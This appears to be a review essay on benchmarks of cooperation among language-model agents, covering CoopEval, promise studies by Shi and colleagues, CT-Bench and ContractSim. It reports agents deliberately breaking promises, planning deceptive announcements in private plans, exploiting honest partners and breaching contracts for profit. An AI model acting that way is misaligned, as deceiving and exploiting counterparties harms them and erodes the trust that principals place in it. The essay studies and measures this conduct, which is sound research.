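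Contracts had the highest average, but repetition came close to them in the prisoner's dilemma and beat them in the trust game. Contracts gained most of their advantage in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round even when they were likely to meet the same partners again. Retaliation is also a poor way to protect public goods, because an agent that stops contributing hurts the other contributors as well as the free-rider, while a contract can charge the free-rider alone.

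The agents were generally good at writing contracts. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposals made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, probably because the two players have different roles and need different payments. Claude's proposals made cooperation an equilibrium 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 percent for the other models. One good proposal was often enough, because agents tended to vote for it and then accept it. Mediation scored lower partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

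Reputation worked far less well than the theorem or the population models would predict. Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record, and they cooperated even less when they saw more of the past. In Krellner and Han's population model, observers use a simple rule to judge whom to think well of. These agents had to interpret a list of past actions themselves, and they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58 percent of decisions.

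A contract can also raise the group's average while leaving one party worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have had if nobody contributed. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have had under full cooperation. The contracts had transferred points from generous signers to others. Claude's average has a wide margin of error, so it may not be typical of the model, but nobody could tell from the group score of 0.88 that any agent did so badly.

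### What happens when successful models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users switched to the models that earned more. They began with equal shares of the six models and updated the shares over 1,000 steps with a version of the replicator equation. The calculation reused the average payoff that each model had earned against each combination of opponents, so the agents played no new games and learned nothing.

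Under repetition, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. With mediators and contracts it rose to about 1, and with no mechanism it fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Tewolde and colleagues give no figure for reputation because partners changed every round, so the researchers could not assign payoffs to fixed match-ups.

Selection helps because models that cooperate with each other earn more than models that don't, as long as the mechanism limits what defectors can take from cooperators. As defectors lose users, cooperators meet fewer defectors and earn more. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B did second best when all models were equally common but second worst by the end. A model that does well among generous or careless partners may do badly once those partners are gone.

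The result depends on which six models were included. None of them was built to exploit the others, and selection can't produce a strategy that no model started with. An agent trained to exploit cooperators might spread where GPT-4o disappeared.

### Contracts without fees, delay or breach

In *CoopEval*, agents pay nothing to make a contract, the payments follow immediately from their actions, and nobody can refuse to pay. An agent can still defect after signing, but it can't keep the money it owes. The score of 0.80 therefore measures how well agents write and accept contracts and respond to the new payoffs. It provides no evidence about whether they would honor a contract they could break.

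Small imperfections in contracts could change how they rank against repetition. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents averaged 1.84 points with contracts, 1.77 with repetition and 1.10 with neither. If agents with contracts behaved the same way but each paid a fee of 0.08 points per game, they would average less than agents with repetition. A fee of 0.75 would erase the gain from contracts. Reliable enforcement matters as much as low fees. For an agent that cares only about its average payoff, a payment of 2 stops deterring defection once it goes through less than half the time.

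*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum et al., 2023) and *Get It Cooperating* (Yan et al., 2024) report early trials of binding contracts and similar commitment devices for language model agents.

*CoopEval* also tests whether agents respond to the chance of future interaction. When Tewolde and colleagues set the continuation probability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, average payoffs were 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84. They conclude that cooperation under repetition is insensitive to this probability.

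All three values are above 0.5, the threshold at which cooperation becomes an equilibrium, and above two-thirds, a stricter threshold that better predicts when people cooperate. An agent that calculated the thresholds perfectly would cooperate at all three values, and so would an agent that ignored the probability. The experiment would need values such as 0.2 and 0.4 to distinguish between them.

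In the reputation tests, when agents saw only their partner's own record, average payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as the continuation probability rose. In theory, a higher chance of continuing should make a good reputation more valuable. The trend comes from one game and did not appear clearly with the richer record, but it gives some reason to doubt that these agents weigh future interactions correctly.

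### Promises that researchers assign

In April 2026, Shi and colleagues tested the opposite extreme, promises that nothing enforced. In this one-shot study, the researchers wrote every public announcement, including the agent's own, before the agent chose its action in private. As in *CoopEval*, the researchers instructed the agent to maximize its payoff.

Nine models played six games in groups of three to five. They departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios on average, and group size made little difference. The rate ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

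Shi and colleagues sort these deviations by their effects on the agent and on the group, because breaking a promise can benefit both, as one of their games shows. Three fishers share a lake, and each can catch up to five fish. If the total is more than nine, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose an agent has announced a catch of two and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the agent catches only one fish, it breaks its promise but saves the lake, and it gets one fish instead of none.

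| Kind of deviation | Agent | Group | Example | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | Catches one fish instead of two and saves the lake | 73% |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | Promises to contribute to a common fund and keeps the money | 38% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Gains | Catches no fish and saves the lake for the others | 28% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Does not gain | Catches one fish more than promised and the lake collapses | 19% |

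In the last column, Shi and colleagues report how often the agent chose each kind of deviation, counting only the scenarios in which that kind was possible. They do this because games offer different opportunities to deviate. Every profitable deviation in the public goods game hurts the group, but none does in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone suffers unless at least one player bears a cost. A model that never deviates selfishly in the volunteer's dilemma has therefore shown no restraint, since it had no opportunity to do so.

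On average, models took win-win opportunities almost twice as often as selfish ones, but individual models varied widely. In the public goods game, GPT-5-mini took every selfish opportunity, while Qwen3-30B took none.

The scenarios cover each possible promise equally often, so an agent that ignored its own promise would match it by chance half the time in the three games with two actions and a sixth of the time in the three games with six actions. Across all six games, it would deviate in 66.7 percent of scenarios, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The average model deviated in 56.6 percent, about ten percentage points less, so the promises seem to have had some influence, though not much.

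The agents' explanations are consistent with this. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. By its ratings, about half of the explanations did not mention the announcement. The share was 83 percent for GPT-5-mini but 19 percent for Qwen3-235B. About a sixth of all explanations described the choice in terms such as lying or breaking a promise, or considered matters such as secrecy and whether others would deviate. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so an agent could have noticed the promise without mentioning it.

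#### Whether an assigned promise counts

An agent that is only told what it announced may not regard the announcement as its own. Shi and colleagues assigned the promises so that every model would face the same opportunities. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it made itself.

In Vanberg's experiment, people kept their own promises more often than someone else's. If language models behave similarly, the one-shot study overstates how often they break their own promises. The study is better evidence about agents that inherit commitments, as when a firm replaces its purchasing agent and the new one finds an agreement on file.

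#### Whether the group would want the promise kept

The lake example shows that some promises are better broken. All three fishers would gladly release the agent from its promise, so it would be a mistake to count breaking it as a failure to cooperate.

But the label "win-win" is accurate only if everyone else does what they announced. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player who volunteers gets 0, and a player who doesn't gets 1 if someone else volunteers and loses 5 if nobody does. Suppose two players have promised to volunteer. Either can back out and gain 1 without harming anyone, provided the other doesn't. If both back out and no one else volunteers, everyone loses 5. Agents that are copies of the same model could all back out in this way, causing serious harm through a deviation that would be harmless if only one of them made it.

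### Promises that agents write themselves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues let agents write their own promises in *When Agents Lie*, a study presented in July 2026. In the first round of the volunteer's dilemma, nearly every agent running Llama 4 Maverick promised to volunteer, but none did, and they all lost 5.

The study uses the same six games, with groups of five agents playing ten rounds. In each round, each agent first writes a private plan of what it intends to do and what it will say. The agents then take turns making public announcements, each seeing the earlier ones, and choose their actions in private. Afterward they learn what everyone promised, did and earned, and rate how much they trust each of the others. Agents act right after promising, whereas in the benchmarks CT-Bench and ContractSim they carry out their promises later.

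Repeated rounds let agents punish broken promises, but their prompts didn't specify whether another round would follow. These agents therefore had less reason to protect future dealings than agents in *CoopEval*, whose prompts gave the probability of another round.

The table shows how often agents broke their promises in groups made up of a single model. The last row combines all six games.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
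|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing in a shared lake | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Joint project that depends on the lowest effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| Broken promises already in the private plan | 65% | 74% | 93% |

No model was reliably honest or dishonest. Promise-breaking rates ranged from 15 to 97 percent across games for GPT-5.2, from 0 to 62 percent for Claude, and from 10 to 99 percent for Llama. A single rate for a model would therefore depend mainly on which games the experimenter chose.

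#### Honest defectors and dishonest cooperators

Broken promises were also a poor predictor of how well a group did. In the bill-splitting game, five diners each order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. Each gets 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive meal, but a diner always does better by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others do.

GPT-5.2 and Llama broke almost all of their promises in this game. The GPT agents generally promised to order the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2. The Llama agents promised to order the expensive meal but ordered the cheap one, so each earned about 3. They kept cooperating for ten rounds while rating their trust in each other near the minimum.

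Claude's agents became more honest without cooperating more. All of them broke their promises in the first round, but only 6 percent did in the second. Their average payoff stayed at about 2 because they kept ordering the expensive meal and just stopped promising not to. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT-5.2, the agents learned to believe each other's announcements that they would defect, so trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4 out of 5 over the first few rounds while every agent still earned 2.

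In other games, honesty and welfare did improve together. The share of promises Claude broke in the public goods game fell from 100 to 8 percent over the ten rounds, and its average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, compared with 7.50 if everyone had contributed fully. In the joint project, Claude kept every promise and always earned the maximum of 5. Cooperation is an equilibrium in that game, so an agent that expects the others to work hard has no reason to break its promise.

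#### What the private plans reveal

Shi and colleagues call a broken promise premeditated if the agent had privately planned something other than what it announced. About 79 percent of the broken promises in single-model groups were premeditated. The share exceeded 96 percent for GPT-5.2 and Llama in the bill-splitting game, but only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's broken promises in the volunteer's dilemma were premeditated. In that game, the model usually announced what it had planned and then did something else after hearing from the others.

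Shi and colleagues caution that a plan, which is text the model generated, may not reflect the process that produces the action. The program also showed each agent its own plan again before the agent made its announcement and before it acted, so an agent might follow a plan to deceive largely because the plan is in front of it. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the answers could differ.

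A plan can still help predict a breach even if it doesn't cause it. When agents planned one action and announced another, they broke the promise about 90 percent of the time. Someone who could read both the plan and the announcement could have predicted most of the breaches. This would be little help to a counterparty, who sees only the announcement, but the agent's own principal might be able to use it.

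### When models treat announcements differently

Agents from different developers may not agree on what an announcement means. Shi and colleagues mixed two models in each group of five and found the largest losses for Llama in the bill-splitting game. The table shows what a single Llama agent earned when it announced first.

| Other four agents | Llama agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.99 | 2.99 |
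| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

The Llama agent earned only 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents, even though it announced last, after hearing all the others. But a lone Claude agent among four Llama agents earned 5.99 when it announced first, while the Llama agents' average fell to 1.95.

Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to differences in how the models interpret the announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts to it, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. When the others announce that they will order the cheap meal, Llama orders it too and then helps pay for the expensive meals they order instead.

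The payoffs are consistent with this account but don't establish it. They imply that a Llama agent ordered the cheap meal in about 30 percent of rounds when the others were all GPT agents, about half when they were all Claude agents, and nearly all when they were all Llama agents. So Llama did respond to its companions, but it may have been reacting to their past behavior instead of their announcements.

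Shi and colleagues also measure how often one agent's action matches another's announcement. When a lone Llama agent announced first in a group of Claude agents, the Claude agents' actions matched Llama's announcement 80 percent of the time, and Llama's actions matched theirs only 55 percent of the time. A match doesn't show that one agent followed another, because an agent that always orders the expensive meal will match any announcement of one. A better test would be to tell all the agents whether announcements are binding and see whether the losses disappear. Shi and colleagues propose a version of this for future work.

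The losses also depend on how many agents of each model are in the group. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents earned 1.53. Two Llama agents among three Claude agents still lost heavily. The result with GPT agents would be hard to explain if Llama were simply too trusting.

A gap in earnings also doesn't always mean that one agent harmed another. In the bar game, an agent that goes out gains 10 if fewer than half the group goes and loses 5 otherwise, while an agent that stays home gets 0. A Claude agent announcing first among four Llama agents averaged 7.40, while the Llama agents averaged 0.04. But Llama agents usually stay home and earned almost nothing in groups of their own kind too, so Claude took an opportunity that they had left unused.

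GPT-5.2 played a public goods game in both *CoopEval* and the ten-round study. With bare promises, groups of GPT-5.2 agents in the ten-round study achieved about 6 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. With binding contracts, the mixed groups in *CoopEval* achieved 88 percent, and GPT-5.2 itself averaged 1.50, the payoff from full cooperation. Contracts probably explain much of this difference, but agents also lost more by contributing in the ten-round study. Each point contributed there returned 0.3 to the contributor in a group of five, compared with 0.5 in *CoopEval*'s groups of three.

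## Tests of agreements carried out over time

In *CoopEval*, payments follow immediately from the agents' actions, and in the promise tests by Shi and colleagues, agents act right after their announcements. Most business agreements leave more time between agreeing and performing. A caterer buys ingredients before the customer has paid for all the food, and by then either side may find it would gain by stopping. Two test suites from 2026 recreate this gap. In CT-Bench, by Wyse and colleagues, agents promise to pay for each other's later moves across a board. In ContractSim, by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, agents negotiate and carry out an eleven-week supply contract.

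### Crossing a board with a partner's chips

CT-Bench is a game for two players, Red and Blue, on a four-by-four board. Both start in the top-left corner and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those two squares are green, and of the other fourteen, seven are red and seven are blue. Entering a square uses up one chip of its color. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green ones, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player who doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six moves and leaves ten chips, for a score of 70.

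The suite has 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can finish without help. On another 20, which Wyse and colleagues call mutually dependent, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

In the main version, players can agree to cover some of each other's moves. For example, Red promises to supply the chips for two red squares on Blue's route, and Blue promises to do the same for two blue squares on Red's. No chips change hands until a player tries to enter one of those squares. The program then prompts the partner to choose whether to honor the promise. A partner who honors it gives up one chip, worth 5 points, and the choice can determine whether the other player scores 0 or 70. Once Red has crossed its last blue square, it needs nothing more from Blue, and it faces no penalty for refusing to supply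 the chips it promised.

### Broken promises and immediate swaps

Wyse and colleagues tested six models from 2025, each playing against a copy of itself. To discourage excessive generosity, they told every agent that it was selfish and should cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. Without contracts, agents broke 32 percent of their promises on average, and the rate ranged from 1 to 94 percent across models.

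The table compares versions of the game in which players make promises, swap chips on the spot, or make promises backed by a contract compiled to code. Scores are the two players' joint reward as a share of the maximum, averaged over all boards.

| Model | Promises broken, no contract | Promises only | Immediate swaps only | Promises and code contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
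| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Average | 32% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Two players who never dealt with each other would score about 0.50 on average, because many boards let at least one player finish alone. Promises therefore helped most models considerably but barely helped Qwen3-30B.

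The two models that broke the fewest promises scored higher with promises than with swaps. The other four scored higher with swaps, which leave no time to break an agreement. This is consistent with delay mainly hurting players who cannot rely on their partners. But six models are too few to establish the pattern, and swaps also differ from promises in what players must work out in advance.

The share of promises an agent breaks is a poor guide to its score by itself. Llama 4 Scout broke more than twice as large a share as GPT-4.1 but scored higher. An agent can also lose points by never making a useful agreement, which the share of broken promises doesn't measure.

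### Contracts in code, in conversation and in points

Players can spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract before anyone moves, and they can still make ordinary promises afterward. Wyse and colleagues compare three forms of contract.

In the code form, the players agree on who will supply the chips for which squares. Another model, Qwen3-235B, acts as a judge and turns their agreement into a structured list, which both players must approve. When a player enters a listed square, the program transfers the chip automatically. A player who has run out of the promised chips scores zero for the whole game.

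In the natural-language form, players negotiate the same kind of agreement, but the judge rereads the negotiation before each move instead of making a list. It decides whether the agreement covers that square, and if so, the program transfers the chip.

In the third form, each player agrees to give its partner between 0 and 20 points if it reaches the goal, and the program transfers the points at the end. The transfer doesn't depend on any particular move, but a player who will receive points if its partner reaches the goal has a reason to help.

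Code contracts raised the average joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89. Nearly all of the increase came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, while the other three models had little room to improve or didn't improve. Code contracts had or tied for the highest completion rate on 45 of the 60 boards where at least one player needed help, compared with only 6 for playing without a contract.

Agents with a code contract were not noticeably better at keeping ordinary promises. They made 38 percent fewer of them but still broke 29 percent of the ones they made. The contract helped by removing their choice about whether to comply.

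The points contract left that decision with the agents and changed their incentives instead. It raised the joint reward only to 0.78, and agents still broke 30 percent of their promises. The effect was somewhat larger on boards where one player controls the last squares before the goal. That player can secure its own route and then abandon its partner. It broke 30 percent of its promises at those squares without a contract and 21 percent with a points contract.

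### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

On boards where the players depended on each other, both finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a code contract and 46 percent with a natural-language contract. Both players finished less often with an enforced natural-language contract than with no contract.

Code and natural-language contracts were about equally generous, both covering about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 per player. Each player needed two, so players usually had to arrange more help during the game. They proposed 3.0 further promises per game and accepted 1.4 under code contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted under natural-language contracts.

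Wyse and colleagues conclude that agents relied too heavily on the natural-language agreement. When agents declined to trade, they cited the existing contract in 94 percent of cases if it was written in natural language and 74 percent if it was written in code, although the contract was often insufficient. The same thing happened with immediate swaps. On mutually dependent boards, natural-language contracts cut the joint reward from 0.93 to 0.64.

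It is less clear why natural language would have this effect. With code, both players see a short list of covered squares before they approve it, so a missing square is easier to notice than it is for players using natural language, who have only a long conversation to consult. A plain-English list that both sides had to approve might therefore work as well as code. Wyse and colleagues didn't test one, so their result supports writing terms down clearly more than it supports using code specifically.

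Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. Only 3 of the judge's 1,155 approvals under natural-language contracts were mistaken, but this check would not detect moves that the judge wrongly refused.

Contracts written as code also benefit here because the board is fixed and fully visible, so players can list every relevant square in advance. Wyse and colleagues note that such precise contracts may do worse when the parties can't foresee every outcome.

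### Who gains on unequal boards

When Red could finish alone and Blue could not, code contracts raised Blue's average score by 68 percent and left Red's about the same, although Red could have asked for more. In one negotiation between two GPT-4.1 agents, Blue needed one red chip. Red first demanded all 20 of Blue's finishing points, and they settled on 18. If both then take a shortest route, Red ends with 83 points and Blue with 57, compared with 70 and 0 if they make no deal.

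Without a contract, no model achieved a result on any unequal board that left both players better off than going alone. Models did so on only 6 percent of those boards with code contracts, 9 percent with natural-language contracts and 10 percent with points contracts. About half of the code contracts on unequal boards gave each player the same number of squares, even though Red needed none. To profit from such a contract, Red has to find a new route that uses Blue's chips, which is harder than asking for points.

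In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when each player could see the other's position and chips, and 5.1 when neither could. An agent that doesn't know how badly its partner needs help has trouble judging how much to ask for in return.

### What self-play hides

Testing a model against its own copies can make breaking promises look self-defeating. Wyse and colleagues had two Qwen3-30B agents play without contracts on boards where each player depended on the other. They averaged only 5.8 points each, since neither would pay for the other. When Qwen3-30B instead played GPT-4.1 and moved first, it averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. Qwen used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped paying, keeping 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43.

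Code contracts largely protected GPT-4.1. With them, its average in the same pairing rose to 48.5, and Qwen's rose to 65.2. The average gain of 0.12 in self-play therefore understates how much a binding contract helps an honest agent that may meet a dishonest one.

A model's promise-keeping also varied with its partner, so a self-play result may not hold with other partners. When it moved first, GPT-4.1 kept 78 percent of its promises against Claude Haiku 4.5 but 27 percent against Qwen3-30B.

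Most of the results come from a single run per board, so each model played only 20 games on mutually dependent boards under each form of contract, and one game changes its completion rate by five percentage points. Wyse and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 five times per board. Compared with the single run, its overall completion rate changed by 10 percentage points under natural-language contracts, 4 without a contract, and about 3 or less under the other two forms, but the ranking of the contract forms stayed the same. Small differences between individual models are therefore unreliable, though the averages across models are fairly reliable.

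### An eleven-week catering contract

ContractSim resembles ordinary business more closely. A customer wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup, which a caterer makes from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. Over eleven weeks, the customer pays in odd-numbered weeks and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in even-numbered weeks, so the customer acts both first and last.

Only the customer knows what the dishes are worth to it, and only the caterer knows the ingredient prices and the risks of loss. In the most uncertain settings, ingredient prices change at random between deliveries, as little as half of an order may arrive even though the caterer pays for all of it, and up to two leftover units of each ingredient spoil between deliveries. The two sides can't communicate after signing, so neither can demand better terms once the other has invested.

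Sajja and colleagues judge whether agents comply by treating a contract as a constraint on behavior. The complete record of the eleven weeks' payments and deliveries either satisfies the contract or doesn't. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise, and a pair of policies counts as compliant if the record has at least a 95 percent chance of satisfying the contract. The remaining 5 percent allows for a caterer that plans carefully but loses too many tomatoes.

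This definition leaves the parties free in everything the contract doesn't cover. For instance, a caterer may stock up when mozzarella is cheap, as long as it delivers the promised dishes. The definition also allows clauses that depend on events, such as one that lets the caterer make up a missing pizza in the next delivery. A language model translates each negotiated agreement into prices, schedules and clauses that a program can check. Sajja and colleagues checked all 159 final agreements by hand and found no translation errors.

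### Three reference players

Sajja and colleagues compare language models with three programmed players. One of the suite's contracts illustrates how each of these players behaves. The caterer owes two pizzas, two pastas and two soups in every delivery, and each delivery is worth \$70 to the customer. The customer owes payments of \$62, \$68, \$12, \$31, \$1 and \$6, totaling \$180. The customer starts with \$200 and the caterer with \$40. This example leaves out the contract's clauses for shortfalls.

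A rational complier does as well as it can for itself while keeping the contract, assuming its partner will keep it too. As the customer, it pays \$62 in week 1. As the caterer, it needs four units of each ingredient in week 2. Because only half of an order may arrive, it has to order eight of each to be sure of having enough, at an average cost of \$48. It then delivers the six dishes. It keeps complying even if its partner doesn't.

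A rational exploiter does whatever is most profitable against a partner that always complies. As the customer, it pays nothing in week 1 and gains if the caterer cooks with its own money. As the caterer, it takes the \$62 and buys no ingredients.

A rational conditional complier starts out like the complier but stops for good once its partner breaches. If the customer doesn't pay in week 1, a conditional caterer buys nothing in week 2 and loses nothing. A conditional customer can still lose money, because it pays \$62 before it can find out that no food is coming. It then withholds the \$68 due in week 3. Across the suite's contracts, conditional customers facing an exploiter ended with an average of \$144 of their \$200.

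### Contracts that leave someone worse off

Sajja and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol in every pairing. The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15 percent of the contracts would leave at least one side worse off than with no deal, even if both sides complied as well as they could.

With little or no randomness, all nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average. With a lot of randomness, seven pairings did so when the food was valuable and the caterer had \$40, but only three did when the food was worth less and the caterer had \$20.

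Good contracts are possible in these settings despite private information. Sajja and colleagues also tested a simple bargaining program that knows only its own side's information, opens with an ambitious demand and lowers it as the deadline approaches. It found contracts that benefited both sides even in the hardest setting, and it generally did better than the language models.

The models rarely added clauses for shortfalls, although such clauses can make a contract more valuable and easier to keep. When Sajja and colleagues prompted the models to consider contingencies, the models added more clauses, but the contracts were hardly more reliable.

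*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds a similar gap between reaching a deal and getting a good one. Agents reached a deal in 98.9 percent of its supply-chain negotiations but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers. With losses from delay included, they achieved 66 percent of the possible gains, compared with 96 percent for ideal bargainers.

### Breach against a cooperative partner

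Sajja and colleagues tested contract performance separately from negotiation by giving new agents 180 ready-made contracts and pairing them with the reference players. The table shows how often the agent breached unilaterally in games against the conditional complier, which never cheats first on purpose. It also shows how many of those breaches another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged deliberate after reading the agent's reasoning.

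| | Customer breached | Deliberate | Caterer breached | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | | 3% | |

Breach rates ranged from 16 to 90 percent of games, and no model was the most reliable in both roles. Breaches that were not deliberate came from misreading the contract or, among caterers, from poor planning. About two-thirds of Gemini's breaches as a caterer were planning failures, in which it meant to deliver but ran out of ingredients or money. A caterer that planned badly could have kept its contract, whereas the agent in *Empty Commitments* is unable to keep its promise from the moment it makes it. The classification of breaches is incomplete for GPT-5.6-Sol, because 63 of its 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning.

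The agents had not negotiated these contracts, although their prompts stated that they had. Like Shi and colleagues' tests of assigned promises, these tests may therefore overstate how often agents would break agreements they had made themselves.

#### The withheld final payment

GPT-5.6-Sol typically paid for every food delivery except the last. It therefore complied in 83 percent of payment weeks but broke the agreement in 90 percent of games.

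Such a breach is hard to deter because it comes late. In the example contract, the customer owes only \$6 after the last delivery, and the caterer has no food left to withhold. Suppose ingredients cost \$24 per delivery and none are lost. The caterer earns \$60 if the customer pays in full and \$54 if the customer withholds the last \$6. Both are better than no deal, so the caterer would sign even if it knew the last payment would never come.

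Sajja and colleagues prove that if an agent can bind itself to a plan and its partner can see that plan beforehand, the agent does best by planning to comply conditionally. But the proof relies on two assumptions that don't hold for the last \$6: that a breach would leave the victim worse off than no deal, and that retaliation would make the breach unprofitable.

#### Caterers that stop delivering

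The caterer has a much larger incentive to breach earlier in the same contract. By week 3, the customer has paid \$130 and received one delivery. The remaining payments total \$50, but the remaining ingredients would cost \$96. A caterer that stops then earns \$106 instead of \$60. Sajja and colleagues describe a Claude caterer that reasoned this way. It delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, and then deliberately breached.

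Later payments would reduce this temptation, but they would give the customer more to gain by withholding money at the end. They would also be harder on a caterer with only \$20 or \$40 for ingredients. Sajja and colleagues generated the contracts with a search program that maximized the two sides' joint benefit on the assumption that both would comply. Payment schedules designed to discourage breach might have lowered breach rates.

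#### Easier contracts and honest gains

Agents did not comply more with easier contracts, which suggests that they weren't breaching because the contracts were too demanding. In the settings with randomness, the breach rate stayed about the same when the chance that a careful player could satisfy the contract rose from 55 to 95 percent. Clauses that excused some shortfalls made no clear difference either. These results are unsurprising for customers, who only have to hand over money they already have. They are less conclusive for caterers, because they combine all three models and Gemini's breaches as a caterer came mostly from poor planning.

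The breaches were profitable. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol ended up \$22 ahead of the conditional complier on average. When Sajja and colleagues excluded any gains from the weeks in which agents breached, all three models did worse than the conditional complier in both roles, so their advantage came from breaking contracts and not from better planning.

Agents were much better at protecting themselves. When the partner breached first, agents stopped carrying out their side of the agreement at some point in at least 89 percent of games. Some were slow to stop. Claude agents playing caterers lost an average of \$20 on ingredients for customers who never paid, while GPT-5.6-Sol lost nothing.

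### Forbidding breach and announcing future dealings

In the main tests, Sajja and colleagues told agents to maximize their own utility. They then reran the tests with an added instruction. In one version, they told agents to avoid breaching unilaterally and to plan ahead so they would not have to. In another, they told agents that they were in a repeated game and that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached. Both versions greatly reduced unilateral breach, to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent of games. Telling agents only to plan ahead had no significant effect, which is further evidence that most breaches were not accidents.

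Compliance cost the agents money. With both instructions, customers' utility fell toward that of the conditional complier, and caterers' utility fell well below it. The caterers may have bought extra ingredients to be safe, since they had been told to plan ahead.

These losses leave out any gain to the other party. When a customer pays its last \$6, the caterer gains the same amount. When a caterer makes a delivery it would otherwise have skipped, it spends about \$24 and the customer receives food worth \$70. One agent's utility can therefore fall while the combined utility of both rises.

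The announcement of repeated dealings is a weak test of whether agents value the future. The agents never actually played again, and the prompt gave no probability of another contract, which a rational agent would need to know. Sajja and colleagues derive the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

where T is the payoff from breaching against a partner who complies, R the payoff when both comply, and P the payoff when neither does. In the example contract, a customer that complies ends with money and food worth \$370. Withholding the last payment raises this to \$376, while a customer with no working agreement has \$200. The customer should therefore pay if the chance of another contract is at least 6/176, or about 3 percent. The caterer's figures are \$106, \$60 and \$0, so it should comply only if the chance is at least 43 percent. An agent that complies in both roles on hearing that the game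 is repeated may be weighing future profits, or it may be taking the sentence as a hint that it should behave well.

### Disposition or obedience

Both suites instruct agents to look after their own interests, so a breach could reflect either the model's own tendencies or the instruction. In ContractSim, adding one sentence prevented most breaches, which is good evidence that the instruction matters. An agent with a strong tendency to cheat would presumably have been harder to change.

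The instruction can't explain everything, however, because models that received the same one behaved very differently. In CT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent of its promises and Qwen3-30B broke 94 percent. Sajja and colleagues also recast one of the uncertain catering settings as hotel cleaning, with all sums multiplied by 100, and as AI hosting, with sums multiplied by 1,000. The three versions are mathematically identical, so an agent that only calculated payoffs would have behaved the same way in all of them. Averaged over both roles and all partners, Claude's unilateral breach rate rose from 32 percent in catering to 44 percent in cleaning and 57 percent in hosting, while Gemini's stayed between 23 and 27 percent. The stories and the sums changed together, so it is unclear which of them affected Claude.

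When the prompt tells an agent to put itself first, a breach is weak evidence that the model would cheat if left to itself, while compliance is some evidence that it wouldn't. A customer that maximizes its own utility in a single contract should always withhold a final payment, so GPT-5.6-Sol, which breached in 90 percent of games, came closest to following its prompt. Claude paid everything it owed in most games, which suggests either some reluctance to cheat or a failure to notice the opportunity. A neutral prompt that describes the contract without telling the agent to put itself first would test the model's own tendencies more directly, but neither suite includes one.

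The two explanations call for different remedies, although a caterer that loses its last payment is equally badly off under either. If agents breach out of obedience, their principals can stop them with a one-sentence instruction. But the principals keep the money when an agent breaches, so Sajja and colleagues expect that reliable compliance will also require outside incentives.

### Late performance and late enforcement

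Both suites test agreements that agents carry out some time after making them. CT-Bench also has a version with immediate swaps for comparison, while ContractSim always lasts eleven weeks.

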